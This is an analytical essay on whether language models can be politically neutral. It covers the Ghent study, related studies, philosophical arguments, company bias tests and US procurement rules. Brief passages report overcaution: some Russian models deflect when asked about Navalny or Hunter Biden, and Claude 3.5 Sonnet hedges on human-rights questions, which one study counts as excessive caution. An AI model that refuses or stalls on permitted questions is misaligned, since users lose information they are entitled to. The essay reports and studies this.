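# Tijl De Bie and Maarten Buyl on why language models may never be ideologically neutral

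## What did the Ghent study test, and what did it find?

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on large amounts of text to generate language. People increasingly get their first account of a politician or a conflict from an LLM, so it matters whether that account is politically slanted. Tijl De Bie, a computer scientist who leads Ghent University's Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics (AIDA) research group, and his Ghent colleague Maarten Buyl think LLMs will always favour some political outlooks over others, and so will never be ideologically neutral. They also think people may not be able to agree on what a neutral answer would look like.

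De Bie and Buyl's evidence is a study they ran with nine co-authors, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). It compared how 19 models describe several thousand political figures. *npj Artificial Intelligence* published it in January 2026, but the numbers below come from the January 2025 arXiv preprint.

The team defines ideology as a set of beliefs about the proper order of society and how to achieve it. This definition is broader than party preference and allows for positions outside the left-right spectrum. A developer's outlook could enter a model through the choice of training text, for example, or through alignment, which means training and instructing the model to behave as its developers intend.

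### How the study worked

For example, to test how Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes Edward Snowden, who leaked US National Security Agency files in 2013, the team gave it only the English prompt "Tell me about Edward Snowden". The model wrote a page of facts about the surveillance programmes, the espionage charge and his Russian citizenship, and noted that some people see him as a hero and others as a traitor. In a new conversation, the team showed the same model this text, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The five possible answers ran from "very negative" to "very positive" and were scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The model chose "neutral", which gave Snowden a score of 0.5.

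The team used a fresh conversation because, in pilot runs, models refused to give a rating much less often when the text seemed to come from a stranger. The team also dropped an extra question asking for a moral evaluation of the person, because it made refusals more common. To choose the final wording, they tried variants on 200 people and kept the one with the fewest unusable answers. This criterion is reassuring because it doesn't favor wordings that happen to produce large political differences.

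Most earlier studies tested models with a political questionnaire. Buyl and colleagues objected that models answer such questions inconsistently, because the result can change with the phrasing or the order of the options, especially on controversial topics. They also objected that hardly anyone uses a chatbot that way, whereas people naturally ask who somebody is, so a questionnaire may reveal little about what users actually read. Researchers call this a problem of ecological validity. A questionnaire also fixes in advance which disagreements it measures, and one built around American parties could easily miss whatever separates a Russian model from a Chinese one.

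The names came from Pantheon, a database of historical figures drawn from Wikipedia. The team kept people born after 1850 who were alive in 1920 or later and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. From this group, it included every social activist, diplomat and political scientist. Everyone else had to meet a popularity threshold, which was low for politicians and soldiers and higher for others, such as novelists and physicists. This left 3,991 people, more than half of them politicians or military figures.

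Each model answered in whichever of the six languages it supports. The study calls one model prompted in one language a respondent, so GPT-4o in French and GPT-4o in Arabic are two respondents. There were 77, and with one answer per person that makes 307,307 responses. (The appendix also lists the languages each model supports, and that list adds up to 68 pairs. The public dataset should show which count is right.)

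The team threw out about one response in seven because the model had declined to describe the person or its description did not match the person's Wikipedia summary. It also dropped a few responses that contained no usable rating, along with names that too few models could describe in a given language, which left 257,417 responses. The filtering was necessary because some models invent biographies, but it also removed behaviour that looks political from the scores. For example, YandexGPT, asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, suggested a web search. GigaChat, another Russian model, was asked to rate a text about the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and replied with a remark about changing the topic.

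To turn ratings of thousands of people into something like an outlook, the team attached ideology tags to each person. It adapted the 61 tags from the Manifesto Project, which codes the contents of party programmes. They include separate tags for support for the European Union and opposition to it. Snowden's tags include freedom and human rights, and criticism of the United States. A respondent's score on a tag is its average rating of everyone with that tag.

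### What the models favoured

Each respondent is therefore represented by a list of 61 averages. Before mapping these lists, the team subtracted each respondent's overall average and each tag's overall average, so a model that rates everybody highly does not stand out on the map for that reason alone. The team then drew the map using principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which the lists differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ next most.

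Buyl and colleagues interpret the horizontal axis, which accounts for 54.7% of the variance, as running from progressive pluralism on the left to conservative nationalism on the right. They interpret the vertical axis, which accounts for 11.3%, as running from criticism of China at the bottom to support for a multipolar, free-market world order at the top. These interpretations are based on which tags are associated with each direction, and the map leaves out about a third of the variation. Respondents prompted in English, French and Spanish sit to the left of those prompted in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Google's Gemini is far to the left, and Jais and Silma, two models built for Arabic speakers, are at the extreme right. Teuken, a German-led model designed to reflect European values, is an outlier at the top left when prompted in French or Spanish.

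The team also averaged the scores by prompting language and, separately, by the region where the developer is based. The preferences below are relative to the other groups.

| Group | By prompting language | By developer's region |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Warmer towards free-market advocates | Cooler towards figures linked to human rights, equality, peace and minority groups |
| Chinese | Warmer towards pro-China figures, very negative towards China's critics | Particularly critical of China's critics |
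| Russian | Warmer towards pro-Russian figures, critical of the West | Warmer towards figures linked to Russia, nationalisation and Marxism |
| Western | Warmer towards figures linked to human rights, equality, multiculturalism, environmentalism and the European Union | Warmer towards figures linked to human rights, equality and minority groups, cooler towards Marxism and nationalisation |

The two columns mostly show the same pattern, and the contrast is sharper when language and region are combined. The team compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English and looked for the people on whom they disagreed most. Those the American models rated higher were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those the Chinese models rated higher were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. I would give this comparison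 more weight than the tags because it concerns named people and needs no labelling.

Models from the same country also differ. Among American models prompted in English, Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with inclusion, equity and sustainability, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty, centralised authority and economic self-reliance. This difference fits the companies' reputations, but the other results fit less well, since the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were close to Grok and Meta's were closer to Gemini.

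Among Chinese models prompted in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable towards figures linked to sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more favourable towards those linked to economic strategy and central planning. Compared with the Chinese group as a whole, one of the two also leaned more towards the United States and Europe, and the other more towards China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that the models differ because Baidu builds for the domestic market while Alibaba wants Qwen to do well on international leaderboards. This is a sensible guess, but the study doesn't test it.

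The team collected its answers between 25 November and 12 December 2024 from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 1.5. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the study cannot establish where today's Gemini or Grok stands ideologically. Interviewed by Dolan (2026) for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, De Bie said the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", and that his concern is the scale at which people will use these systems.

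### How far to trust the measurements

The most questionable feature of the design is that each model grades its own text. A high score for a politician could mean that the model wrote a favorable description or that it rated a lukewarm one as favorable. Buyl and colleagues accept this and count both stages as part of the position they want to measure. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that models differ, but less so if the aim is to show what users are exposed to, because users only see the description. Having one fixed grader, or a panel of human readers, score all the descriptions would separate the two effects, and the team has published the data needed to try this.

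The rating scales may also mean different things in different languages. Respondents prompted in Arabic and Chinese gave higher ratings on average, and those prompted in Russian gave the lowest. The selected people may have a better reputation in Arabic and Chinese texts, or the models may reproduce a pattern known from surveys of humans, in which people in some cultures avoid harsh ratings. The team considered subtracting the difference but decided against it because every respondent rated Nicholas Winton "very positive", so the adjustment would create a disagreement about him where none exists. The team instead looked at the largest relative differences and at averages over tags. This accounts for a uniform tendency to give high ratings, but it would not detect a model that inflates ratings only for certain kinds of people.

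The tags are weaker. GPT-4 assigned them after reading each person's English Wikipedia summary, and the paper warns that this may introduce a Western bias, particularly for labels such as "peace" or "involved in corruption". It argues that tagging errors make the findings less statistically significant, which is true of random errors, because they blur differences, but not of systematic ones. GPT-4 marked Snowden as favourable to Russia, presumably because the summary mentions his Russian citizenship. If it did the same with other exiles, the "pro-Russia" score would partly measure something else. It is safer to read each tag as "people whom GPT-4, going by English Wikipedia, associates with this idea".

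Buyl and colleagues also acknowledge that the sample contains too many Western figures, especially Americans, and too few Africans, which they attribute to the greater global prominence of Western figures. Every model received the same list, so the skew does not by itself create differences between them, but a tag such as human rights depends heavily on Western examples.

The paper gives less attention to the problem that the averages for each language come from different sets of models. According to the appendix, nine models were tested in Russian, three of them Russian, and nine in Chinese, four of them Chinese. Differences between the language averages may therefore partly reflect which models were tested, and differences between the regional averages may partly reflect which languages were used. The result for Arab countries, the most striking of the regional ones, depends on just two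 fairly small models. Six models were tested in all six languages, and a comparison restricted to them would have been cleaner. The comparisons within the United States and within China are better evidence about developers than the regional averages are, because they keep the language fixed.

Despite its title, the study measured only the ideology of the models, not that of their creators. It found that the models' positions match what people would expect of the companies and countries behind them; De Bie told Dolan that they align with what are "commonly perceived" to be the creators' views. The team could not identify causes, since most developers disclose too little about how they build their models, but they argue that regional differences point to design choices as well as to the text available in each language. Later work by Bladon and Bent (2026) gives this some support. In *It's the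 humans, not the data*, they tested seven pairs of openly available models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers shape a raw model's behaviour. They traced geopolitical bias to that stage and found that the prompt language amplified it.

### The maker or the language?

Two tests from 2026 bear directly on the claim that models reflect their creators, and both make trouble for it.

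Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, treats the Ghent study as a counterclaim to the common finding that models all lean the same way, and tests it by placing Chinese and Western models in one political space. Before the 2023 election, candidates for the Swiss National Council filled in a questionnaire called Smartvote, with 75 questions on issues such as a national minimum wage. Barmettler built a map from the answers of 184 elected members, then gave the same questions to 66 models from five countries and added them to the map. All 66 landed in a small area left of the parliament's centre. On the main left–right axis, they were less spread out than the members of most single parties. There was no detectable relationship between where a model came from and its position (p = 0.872).

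If a model's national origin affected everything it produces, the Chinese and American models in Barmettler's test should have differed at least a little. But I don't think his result refutes the Ghent study, because the two tests cover such different subjects. A Chinese developer has a much more obvious reason to care how its model describes a Hong Kong dissident than how it answers a question about a Swiss minimum wage. Barmettler's test also included no Russian or Arab models, used a questionnaire in German only, and, as he concedes, had limited power to detect small effects.

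In his second experiment, he gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. One refused almost every question in the main condition. The other eight no longer sided most with the left, and most of them agreed best with parties of the centre and centre-right. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. If the same model can look left-wing on one Swiss test and centrist on another, agreement on a third kind of question can't be assumed.

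Barmettler also used the referendums to test whether the prompt's language affects a model's answers, since the Swiss government publishes its booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the votes, Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, and Mistral's model on 50%. Mistral's model voted yes on 17% of proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although the Romansh figure is unreliable because the model refused so many of the questions. The prompt's language can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the model.

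Wang's *Clash of Languages* (2026) is the broadest measurement of this so far, covering 16 languages, 14 contested topics and 11 models from five countries. The models wrote about 74,000 passages, some arguing for a position, some against it, and some neutral. For each combination of model, language and topic, Wang trained a simple classifier to tell the "for" passages from the "against" ones, then checked where the supposedly neutral passages fell between them. The language of the prompt explained roughly five times as much of the systematic variation in that neutral point as the choice of model did. The models also shifted in similar ways. The average neutral point of the other ten models predicted fairly well how any one model's would vary across languages and topics (a mean correlation of 0.61).

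This supports the Ghent finding that language matters, but it suggests a smaller role for the creators, whom the title of De Bie and Buyl's paper emphasises. On Wang's measure, switching from English to Arabic changes the result more than switching from one company's model to another's. However, the measure could miss some differences between models, because it compares each model's neutral text with that same model's arguments for and against. If everything one model wrote on a topic, from its most favourable passage to its most hostile, were closer to Beijing's position than what another model wrote, the neutral point could still be the same for both.

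Other studies of prompting language do not all agree. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) put disputes between pairs of countries to models in English, Russian, French and Chinese and found only marginal differences. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) found clear leanings in some languages, such as Persian and Portuguese, but in many others the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no leaning. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises conflicting findings: a test of fifteen models in 33 languages found that changing the language shifted a model more than assigning it a nationality did, while a more recent study found that political opinions largely carry over across languages.

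Differences in subject matter may explain some of this disagreement. *We're Cooked!* (2026) describes 2025 work by Kim and Kim in which models adapted to the language of the question on factual matters, but on disputed political questions their answers reflected the culture of their training, whichever language the user chose. That would fit the Ghent results fairly well, since the sharpest disagreements there were over dissidents and heads of state. It would also explain why answers to a questionnaire on Swiss domestic policy showed no trace of where a model was made.

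## Why do they say neutrality cannot be defined, and does the argument hold?

De Bie told Dolan in February 2026 that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". Between them, the interview and the study give roughly this argument:

1. Models describe the same political figures differently.
2. People disagree about which description is neutral, particularly if they come from different cultures.
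3. A model can't escape the problem by sticking to facts, because it has to choose which facts to emphasise.
4. So nobody has a standpoint from which to call one model neutral and the rest biased.

Claude's description of Edward Snowden illustrates the point about emphasis. It listed the privacy debate and the changes to surveillance law that followed his leaks, but mentioned no damage to intelligence work. A former intelligence officer could fairly complain about that omission, and a supporter of Snowden could complain that the text gave "traitor" as much weight as "hero". Both complaints could be valid even if every sentence were true. De Bie accepts that a model can be more balanced by offering several viewpoints, but says it will still have to make "subjective choices as to what to emphasize".

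The study is worded more cautiously than the interview. Buyl and colleagues write that neutrality "may be" impossible to achieve, and call it a concept that culture and ideology define. This differs from De Bie's claim that neutrality cannot be defined. If every culture defines neutrality in its own way, the word has too many definitions rather than none.

### What Foucault, Gramsci and Mouffe contribute

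Buyl and colleagues attribute this view to three thinkers but don't defend it at length. They cover Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci in one sentence, without page numbers. They cite Foucault's *Discipline and Punish*, a history of the prison in which he argues that knowledge about people and power over them develop together, for instance through examinations and case files. Gramsci, an Italian Marxist, argued that a dominant class rules partly by consent, because people come to accept its view of the world as common sense.

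For LLMs, this suggests that an answer may seem neutral only because the reader already shares its assumptions. A Western reader of the Ghent results, for example, may take warmth towards human rights activists as the baseline and see only the other models as slanted. This is a useful warning, but it only explains how a slanted account can pass for neutral, and doesn't show that every account is slanted.

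The political theorist Chantal Mouffe offers more of an argument. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), she criticises John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas, who both thought that citizens with different values could reach a reasoned agreement on basic political principles. Rawls tried to keep religious and moral doctrines out of the agreement, while Habermas relied on fair rules of discussion and left the outcome open. Each accused the other of depending on contested ideas while claiming to avoid them, and Mouffe thinks both were right.

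Mouffe also draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that there can be no "purely neutral procedures", because people can follow a procedure together only if they already agree in many of their judgments about how to apply it. Her alternative, agonistic pluralism, gives up on a neutral consensus and lets rival outlooks compete openly. She still wants some limits on which views count as legitimate, but she wants people to admit that these limits are political rather than present them as requirements of reason or morality.

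Mouffe's main argument, against the hope that citizens will agree, applies less well to LLMs, because a chatbot can report that they disagree. Her point about procedures is harder to avoid. "Present the main views fairly" is a procedure, and whoever applies it has to judge which views are the main ones.

### What differences between models can prove

Three claims are easy to confuse and harder to combine than De Bie's remark implies: that no current model is neutral, that no model could be, and that the word has no agreed meaning. If "neutral" meant nothing, "no model can be neutral" would mean nothing either. A more charitable reading is that, whatever definition someone proposes, some reasonable people will reject it, and a model that satisfies it will look slanted to them.

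The Ghent results don't establish even the claim about current models. The models disagree over Hong Kong politicians, so they can't all be neutral, but one of them may be. To rule that out, De Bie needs the premise that people share no standard for picking out the neutral one. The study has no data on this because the researchers questioned models, not people.

Other work offers some evidence for the premise. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, points to the hostile media effect, a well-replicated finding that people perceive even careful, balanced news stories as biased when the topic is controversial enough. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) also describes research in which models gave different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani when asked which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. Everyone might agree that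 all users should get the same answer but disagree about what it should be.

But people who disagree about a definition can still agree about clear cases. If a model wrote a flattering poem about one candidate and refused to write one about the candidate's opponent, few supporters of either would call it neutral. The disagreement De Bie describes is therefore a much bigger obstacle to certifying that a model is neutral than to identifying one that isn't.

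Buyl and colleagues decline to say which models are more neutral, and they warn readers not to treat their results as an accusation of bias. Their method couldn't determine which models are more neutral, because it measures each model against the others. It subtracts the averages, so zero on the team's charts means only "typical of this sample". The invented scores below show the effect of adding a model to the sample.

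| Model | Score on one tag | Distance from the average of A, B and C (0.6) | Distance from the average once D joins (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0 |
| D | 1.0 | | +0.3 |

B looks central at first. After D is added, C looks central, although neither model's answers have changed. The centre of the real charts would also have been somewhere else if they had included more Chinese models and fewer American ones.

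The uncentred scores don't provide a neutral point either. Most ratings were "positive" or "very positive", and hardly anyone wants the kind of neutrality in which a model gives a "neutral" 0.5 both to a war criminal and to Nicholas Winton, who helped rescue children from Czechoslovakia before the Second World War.

### Neutral in procedure, aim or effect

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls himself distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. A procedure is neutral if people can justify it without appealing to contested moral values. An institution is neutral in aim if it is not designed to favour a particular outlook, and neutral in effect if it makes no outlook more or less likely to win followers. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible and did not claim neutrality of procedure for his own theory, but he defended neutrality of aim.

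For LLMs, neutrality of effect isn't even a good goal. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several models made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. The models had instructions to discuss politics and include their own thoughts, but not to persuade anyone. Stray argues that such a shift isn't proof of bias, because it matters why people changed their minds. A developer could train a model to leave every voter's intention unchanged, but that model would have to hide good arguments or lie.

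Mouffe objects to neutrality of procedure, so neutrality of aim largely withstands both arguments. A developer can sincerely try not to favour any outlook, or deliberately favour one. But readers can't judge from good intentions whether the resulting text is slanted, and the Ghent study looked only at outputs, so it can't establish what developers intended.

A concept can be useful even if it has several incompatible meanings. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, compare neutrality with fairness in algorithms that make predictions about people. Three common criteria of fairness provably can't all hold at once unless the predictions are perfect or the groups have the same underlying rate of whatever is being predicted. People still have good reason to call some algorithms unfair. When researchers tested models on 18 real datasets and allowed small differences between groups instead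 of requiring exact equality, they found plenty that came close to meeting incompatible criteria together.

Dai and Xiao also rely on Wittgenstein, though for nearly the opposite purpose to Mouffe's. Wittgenstein observed that no feature is common to all games and only to games, yet people use the word "game" without difficulty. "Neutral" could likewise lack a strict definition and still be informative. This is a good reply to the claim that neutrality "cannot even be defined", since the same is true of many useful words. It is less helpful to a developer who has to choose between two measures that give opposite results.

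### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, agree with De Bie that full neutrality is impossible. They argue that holding neutrality as an ideal means endorsing values such as tolerance, that moderate views are a political position like any other, and that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. They also see technical obstacles, since the training text and the people who rate a model's answers have their own biases. And because a model's output is partly random, it could be neutral on average and still slanted in a particular answer.

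The argument about silence concerns neutrality of effect, which Rawls had already given up. The argument about moderates is stronger, because it refutes the popular idea that a centrist model is neutral.

Fisher and colleagues still think developers should try to get closer to neutrality. They follow the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight approximations of neutrality. Four apply to a single answer (the output level), three to a model's behaviour across many answers (the system level), and one to all available models together (the ecosystem level).

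| Level | Approximation | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users get no help, and may miss information about their own rights |
| Output | Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering directly | Users may be confused, and a stated fact can look like an endorsement |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Answers get long, weak views can look as credible as strong ones, and someone must decide what is "reasonable" |
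| Output | Output transparency | The model labels its answer as slanted | The slanted answer can still influence people |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The model treats similar questions alike, whoever asks | Answers can't be personal, and may be uniformly slanted |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's outlook | Users see fewer opposing views |
| System | System transparency | The developer documents the model's leanings | The leanings remain, and can sway even users who know about them |
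| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different leanings coexist | Users face contradictory answers, and need to know each model's leanings |

Raz's point works well against the claim that neutrality can't be achieved. No road is perfectly flat, but some are flatter than others, and it makes sense to prefer them. Ranking models this way requires an agreed idea of neutrality, though, and the eight approximations don't share one. Uniform neutrality requires a model to give a socialist and a libertarian the same answer, while reflective neutrality requires it to give them different ones, so a developer who moves closer to one moves away from the other. Developers can use the table to choose an approximation, but they can't add up its rows to get one score for how neutral a model is.

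Fisher and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tested their framework. They had to decide how a model should answer each kind of question, and they acknowledge that these decisions were subjective. For opinion questions drawn from the Political Compass test and similar sources, they wanted the model to present several views, and GPT-4o did so 99.3% of the time. For 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead gave several views on 68.8% of them, which they counted as excessive caution.

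Many people would agree that a model shouldn't balance the case for and against slavery. Treating human rights as settled may well be right too, but it means taking a side in a disagreement. In the Ghent study, attitudes to people associated with human rights were among the clearest differences between Western and Arab models.

### Letting the two sides judge

Stray would ask the people who disagree, rather than experts, what a neutral answer looks like. They approve of an answer if they say it fairly includes their perspective. Under his definition, "maximum equal approval", the best answer to a controversial question has the same approval rate on each side, and that rate is as high as possible. An answer that 60% of each side approve of therefore beats one that 80% of one side and 40% of the other approve of, even though the average is the same if the sides are equally large. It also beats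 one that only 30% of each side approve of.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn this into a formula. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer y to a prompt x. First discard every answer that someone could replace with another that one side likes more and the other likes no less. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, P(x). The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

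y* = argmin over y in P(x) of |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

They tested the definition on 7,434 people in the United States and 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Participants gave their own position on an issue, then read an AI answer and rated it without knowing which model had written it. There were eight kinds of answer. Five were the default answers of five models, and three were answers GPT-5.4 wrote on instruction, one for each side and one balanced. The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

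On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, on a scale from 0 to 1. The balanced answer ranked as the most neutral on 60% of issues, and its average scores from the more conservative and more liberal sides were almost identical (0.68 and 0.69). GPT-5.4's default answer scored 0.60 and 0.72.

This is the best evidence against De Bie's premise that people can't agree on what is neutral, because it shows that people who disagree about a policy can still approve of the same description of the dispute. Their approval was modest, however, since a score of 0.60 is closer to the midpoint of the scale (0.5) than to "agree" (0.75). Some people also reject balance itself. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin", and on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one written for their side.

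The test also left out the cases that matter most to De Bie. He stresses disagreement between cultures, but all the participants lived in one country. The questions were about policy, whereas the Ghent prompts asked for a description of a person, and much of the slant in such a description may lie in which facts the model includes. Stray and colleagues expect their method to discourage misleading answers, since the side that loses out will object, but they leave this for future research.

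The hardest problem is deciding who counts as a side. Suppose 60% of group A and 60% of group B approve of one answer, and 50% of each approve of another. The first answer wins. Now add group C, of whom 20% approve of the first answer and 50% of the second. The second answer now has the smallest gap and becomes the neutral one, although nobody in A or B has changed their mind. The centre depends on which people are included, much as it depended on which models were sampled in the earlier example, where adding a fourth model moved the average.

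Stray calls choosing the groups perhaps the most challenging part of his proposal, and thinks it may be practical to consider as few as three to five. His rule of thumb is that a view deserves a place if many people hold it or it affects many people. The 2026 paper suggests a more exact method, which is to choose a number of sides, k, and guarantee representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With five sides, a group would need at least a fifth of the population.

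Someone still has to choose k and the population for that rule. Beijing's view of the Hong Kong protests would easily qualify in a worldwide survey but might not in a survey of Americans. Giving the sides equal weight is also a choice. Stray and colleagues defend it as the fairest starting point, but acknowledge the criticism that treating unequal groups equally can preserve the existing balance of power.

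De Bie's objection still applies, but in a weaker form. "Neutral between these groups, on this question" has a clear meaning, and researchers can test it, but nobody has supplied a neutral way to choose the groups. This is close to Mouffe's view that any limits on legitimate disagreement are political. She asks democracies to say openly where they have drawn those limits, and it would be reasonable to ask the same of developers.

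Buyl and colleagues cite Mouffe in favour of having many models with different outlooks. Stray also cites her, but in favour of including even repugnant views within a single answer, because people whom a democracy shuts out may turn against it. He thinks letting people choose among slanted models is not enough, since it sends them into "congenial filter bubbles", and any widely used model will still need a default answer to questions its developer never foresaw.

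## What does it mean for claims that an AI is unbiased?

The companies behind the most widely used models already set such defaults, and they say they try not to favour any side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins, "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." Anthropic writes that it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. Both companies have published tests to support these claims, and the US government now has rules on the neutrality of the models it buys. If De Bie is right, no test can establish that a model is neutral, but tests may still provide useful information.

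### What the companies measure

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from US party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five versions of a question, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the first version contains the phrase "racist border militarization" and the last begins "Our country is being invaded". Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

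OpenAI gives worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two older models, and reports that the GPT-5 models cut bias by about 30%. Neutral questions produced little or no bias, and charged questions produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most responses have nothing to do with politics. If, hypothetically, one in a hundred were political, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of political answers. A rate of 0.01% would also mean 100,000 biased responses in every billion.

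The standard behind these scores combines two of the approximations that Fisher and colleagues list. A model should cover the same ground however the user slants the question (uniform neutrality), and it should include the other side where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" (reasonable pluralism). Someone has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and in this case OpenAI made that decision. It refined the grader with reference answers written to fit its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. A low score therefore means that an answer is close to OpenAI's idea of objectivity. Even the reference answers didn't score zero.

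Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead uses pairs of requests that set the same task from two opposing perspectives, for example on Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, and the tasks include persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded how often the models being tested acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused.

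On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, the standing instructions a company places before each conversation, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences may have affected the results.

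Anthropic's newer models score about the same or higher. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for funny stories with a political message and requests to persuade the user of something. Refusals also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%.

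Anthropic checked the grader by having other models repeat some of the work. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgments of even-handedness, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This shows the grading is consistent, but two models can agree because they share assumptions. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes some of the disagreements. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer merely acknowledged that the issue was complex or one side got a noticeably more persuasive case. The two graders applied the same written criteria differently, which is a small example of Mouffe's point about procedures.

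### What a matched pair can still show

Gemini and Grok were far apart in the Ghent study, yet they scored within a point of each other on Anthropic's test. Anthropic tested later versions, so the models may have converged. Even if they haven't, both results could be right, because a model can write equally good essays for two parties and still describe one party's politicians more warmly when a user asks who they are. De Bie and Buyl measured slant in such descriptions, which Anthropic's test hardly covers.

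Testing a model with matched requests doesn't require a neutral point, which is a big advantage if De Bie is right. Anthropic's own example of a failure is a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, and people on both sides can see that difference. Failing the test is therefore good evidence that a model treats the two sides unequally, though passing it is weak evidence of neutrality.

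Someone still has to decide which requests match. An essay arguing that humans are warming the planet and one arguing that they aren't take opposing positions, but the evidence for them isn't equally strong, so a model that made them equally convincing would mislead people. The overall score also doesn't show the direction of any slant. If 5% of pairs are uneven, the score is the same whether conservatives got the worse answer in all of them or half of them. Both companies also concentrated on US politics. OpenAI says early results suggest the five faults it tests for are the main ones elsewhere too, but that doesn't establish that people elsewhere would agree on what counts as one of those faults.

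"Unbiased" is therefore too strong a word for what either company has measured. Anthropic could accurately say that its models give similar help to opposing sides on a published set of mostly American questions, as judged by another model. Anyone can check that claim because Anthropic has released the prompts and the grading instructions. The company concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

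### Rules that demand neutrality

In the United States, the demand for neutrality began with *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It covers only the LLMs that federal agencies buy. Under the order, the government should be "hesitant to regulate" private models but should not buy any that sacrifice accuracy "to ideological agendas".

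Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes the order's definition, which requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end ...".

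This definition is mostly what Rawls called neutrality of aim. A developer doesn't seem to break the rule about encoding judgments if its model leans left by accident, or if it slants the model deliberately and tells users. That makes the definition less demanding than the word "neutral" suggests. It is also one-sided, since the only dogma it names is one held by the president's opponents. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* questions what a ban on such dogmas means in practice.

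The budget office followed on 11 December 2025 with the White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires new LLM contracts to address compliance. The definition quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) is nearly the same but omits "such as DEI". Agencies judge compliance largely from information the vendor supplies.

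According to *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, agencies should identify which disclosure terms are material to payment, and can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They must also give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. The guidance expires in December 2027. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

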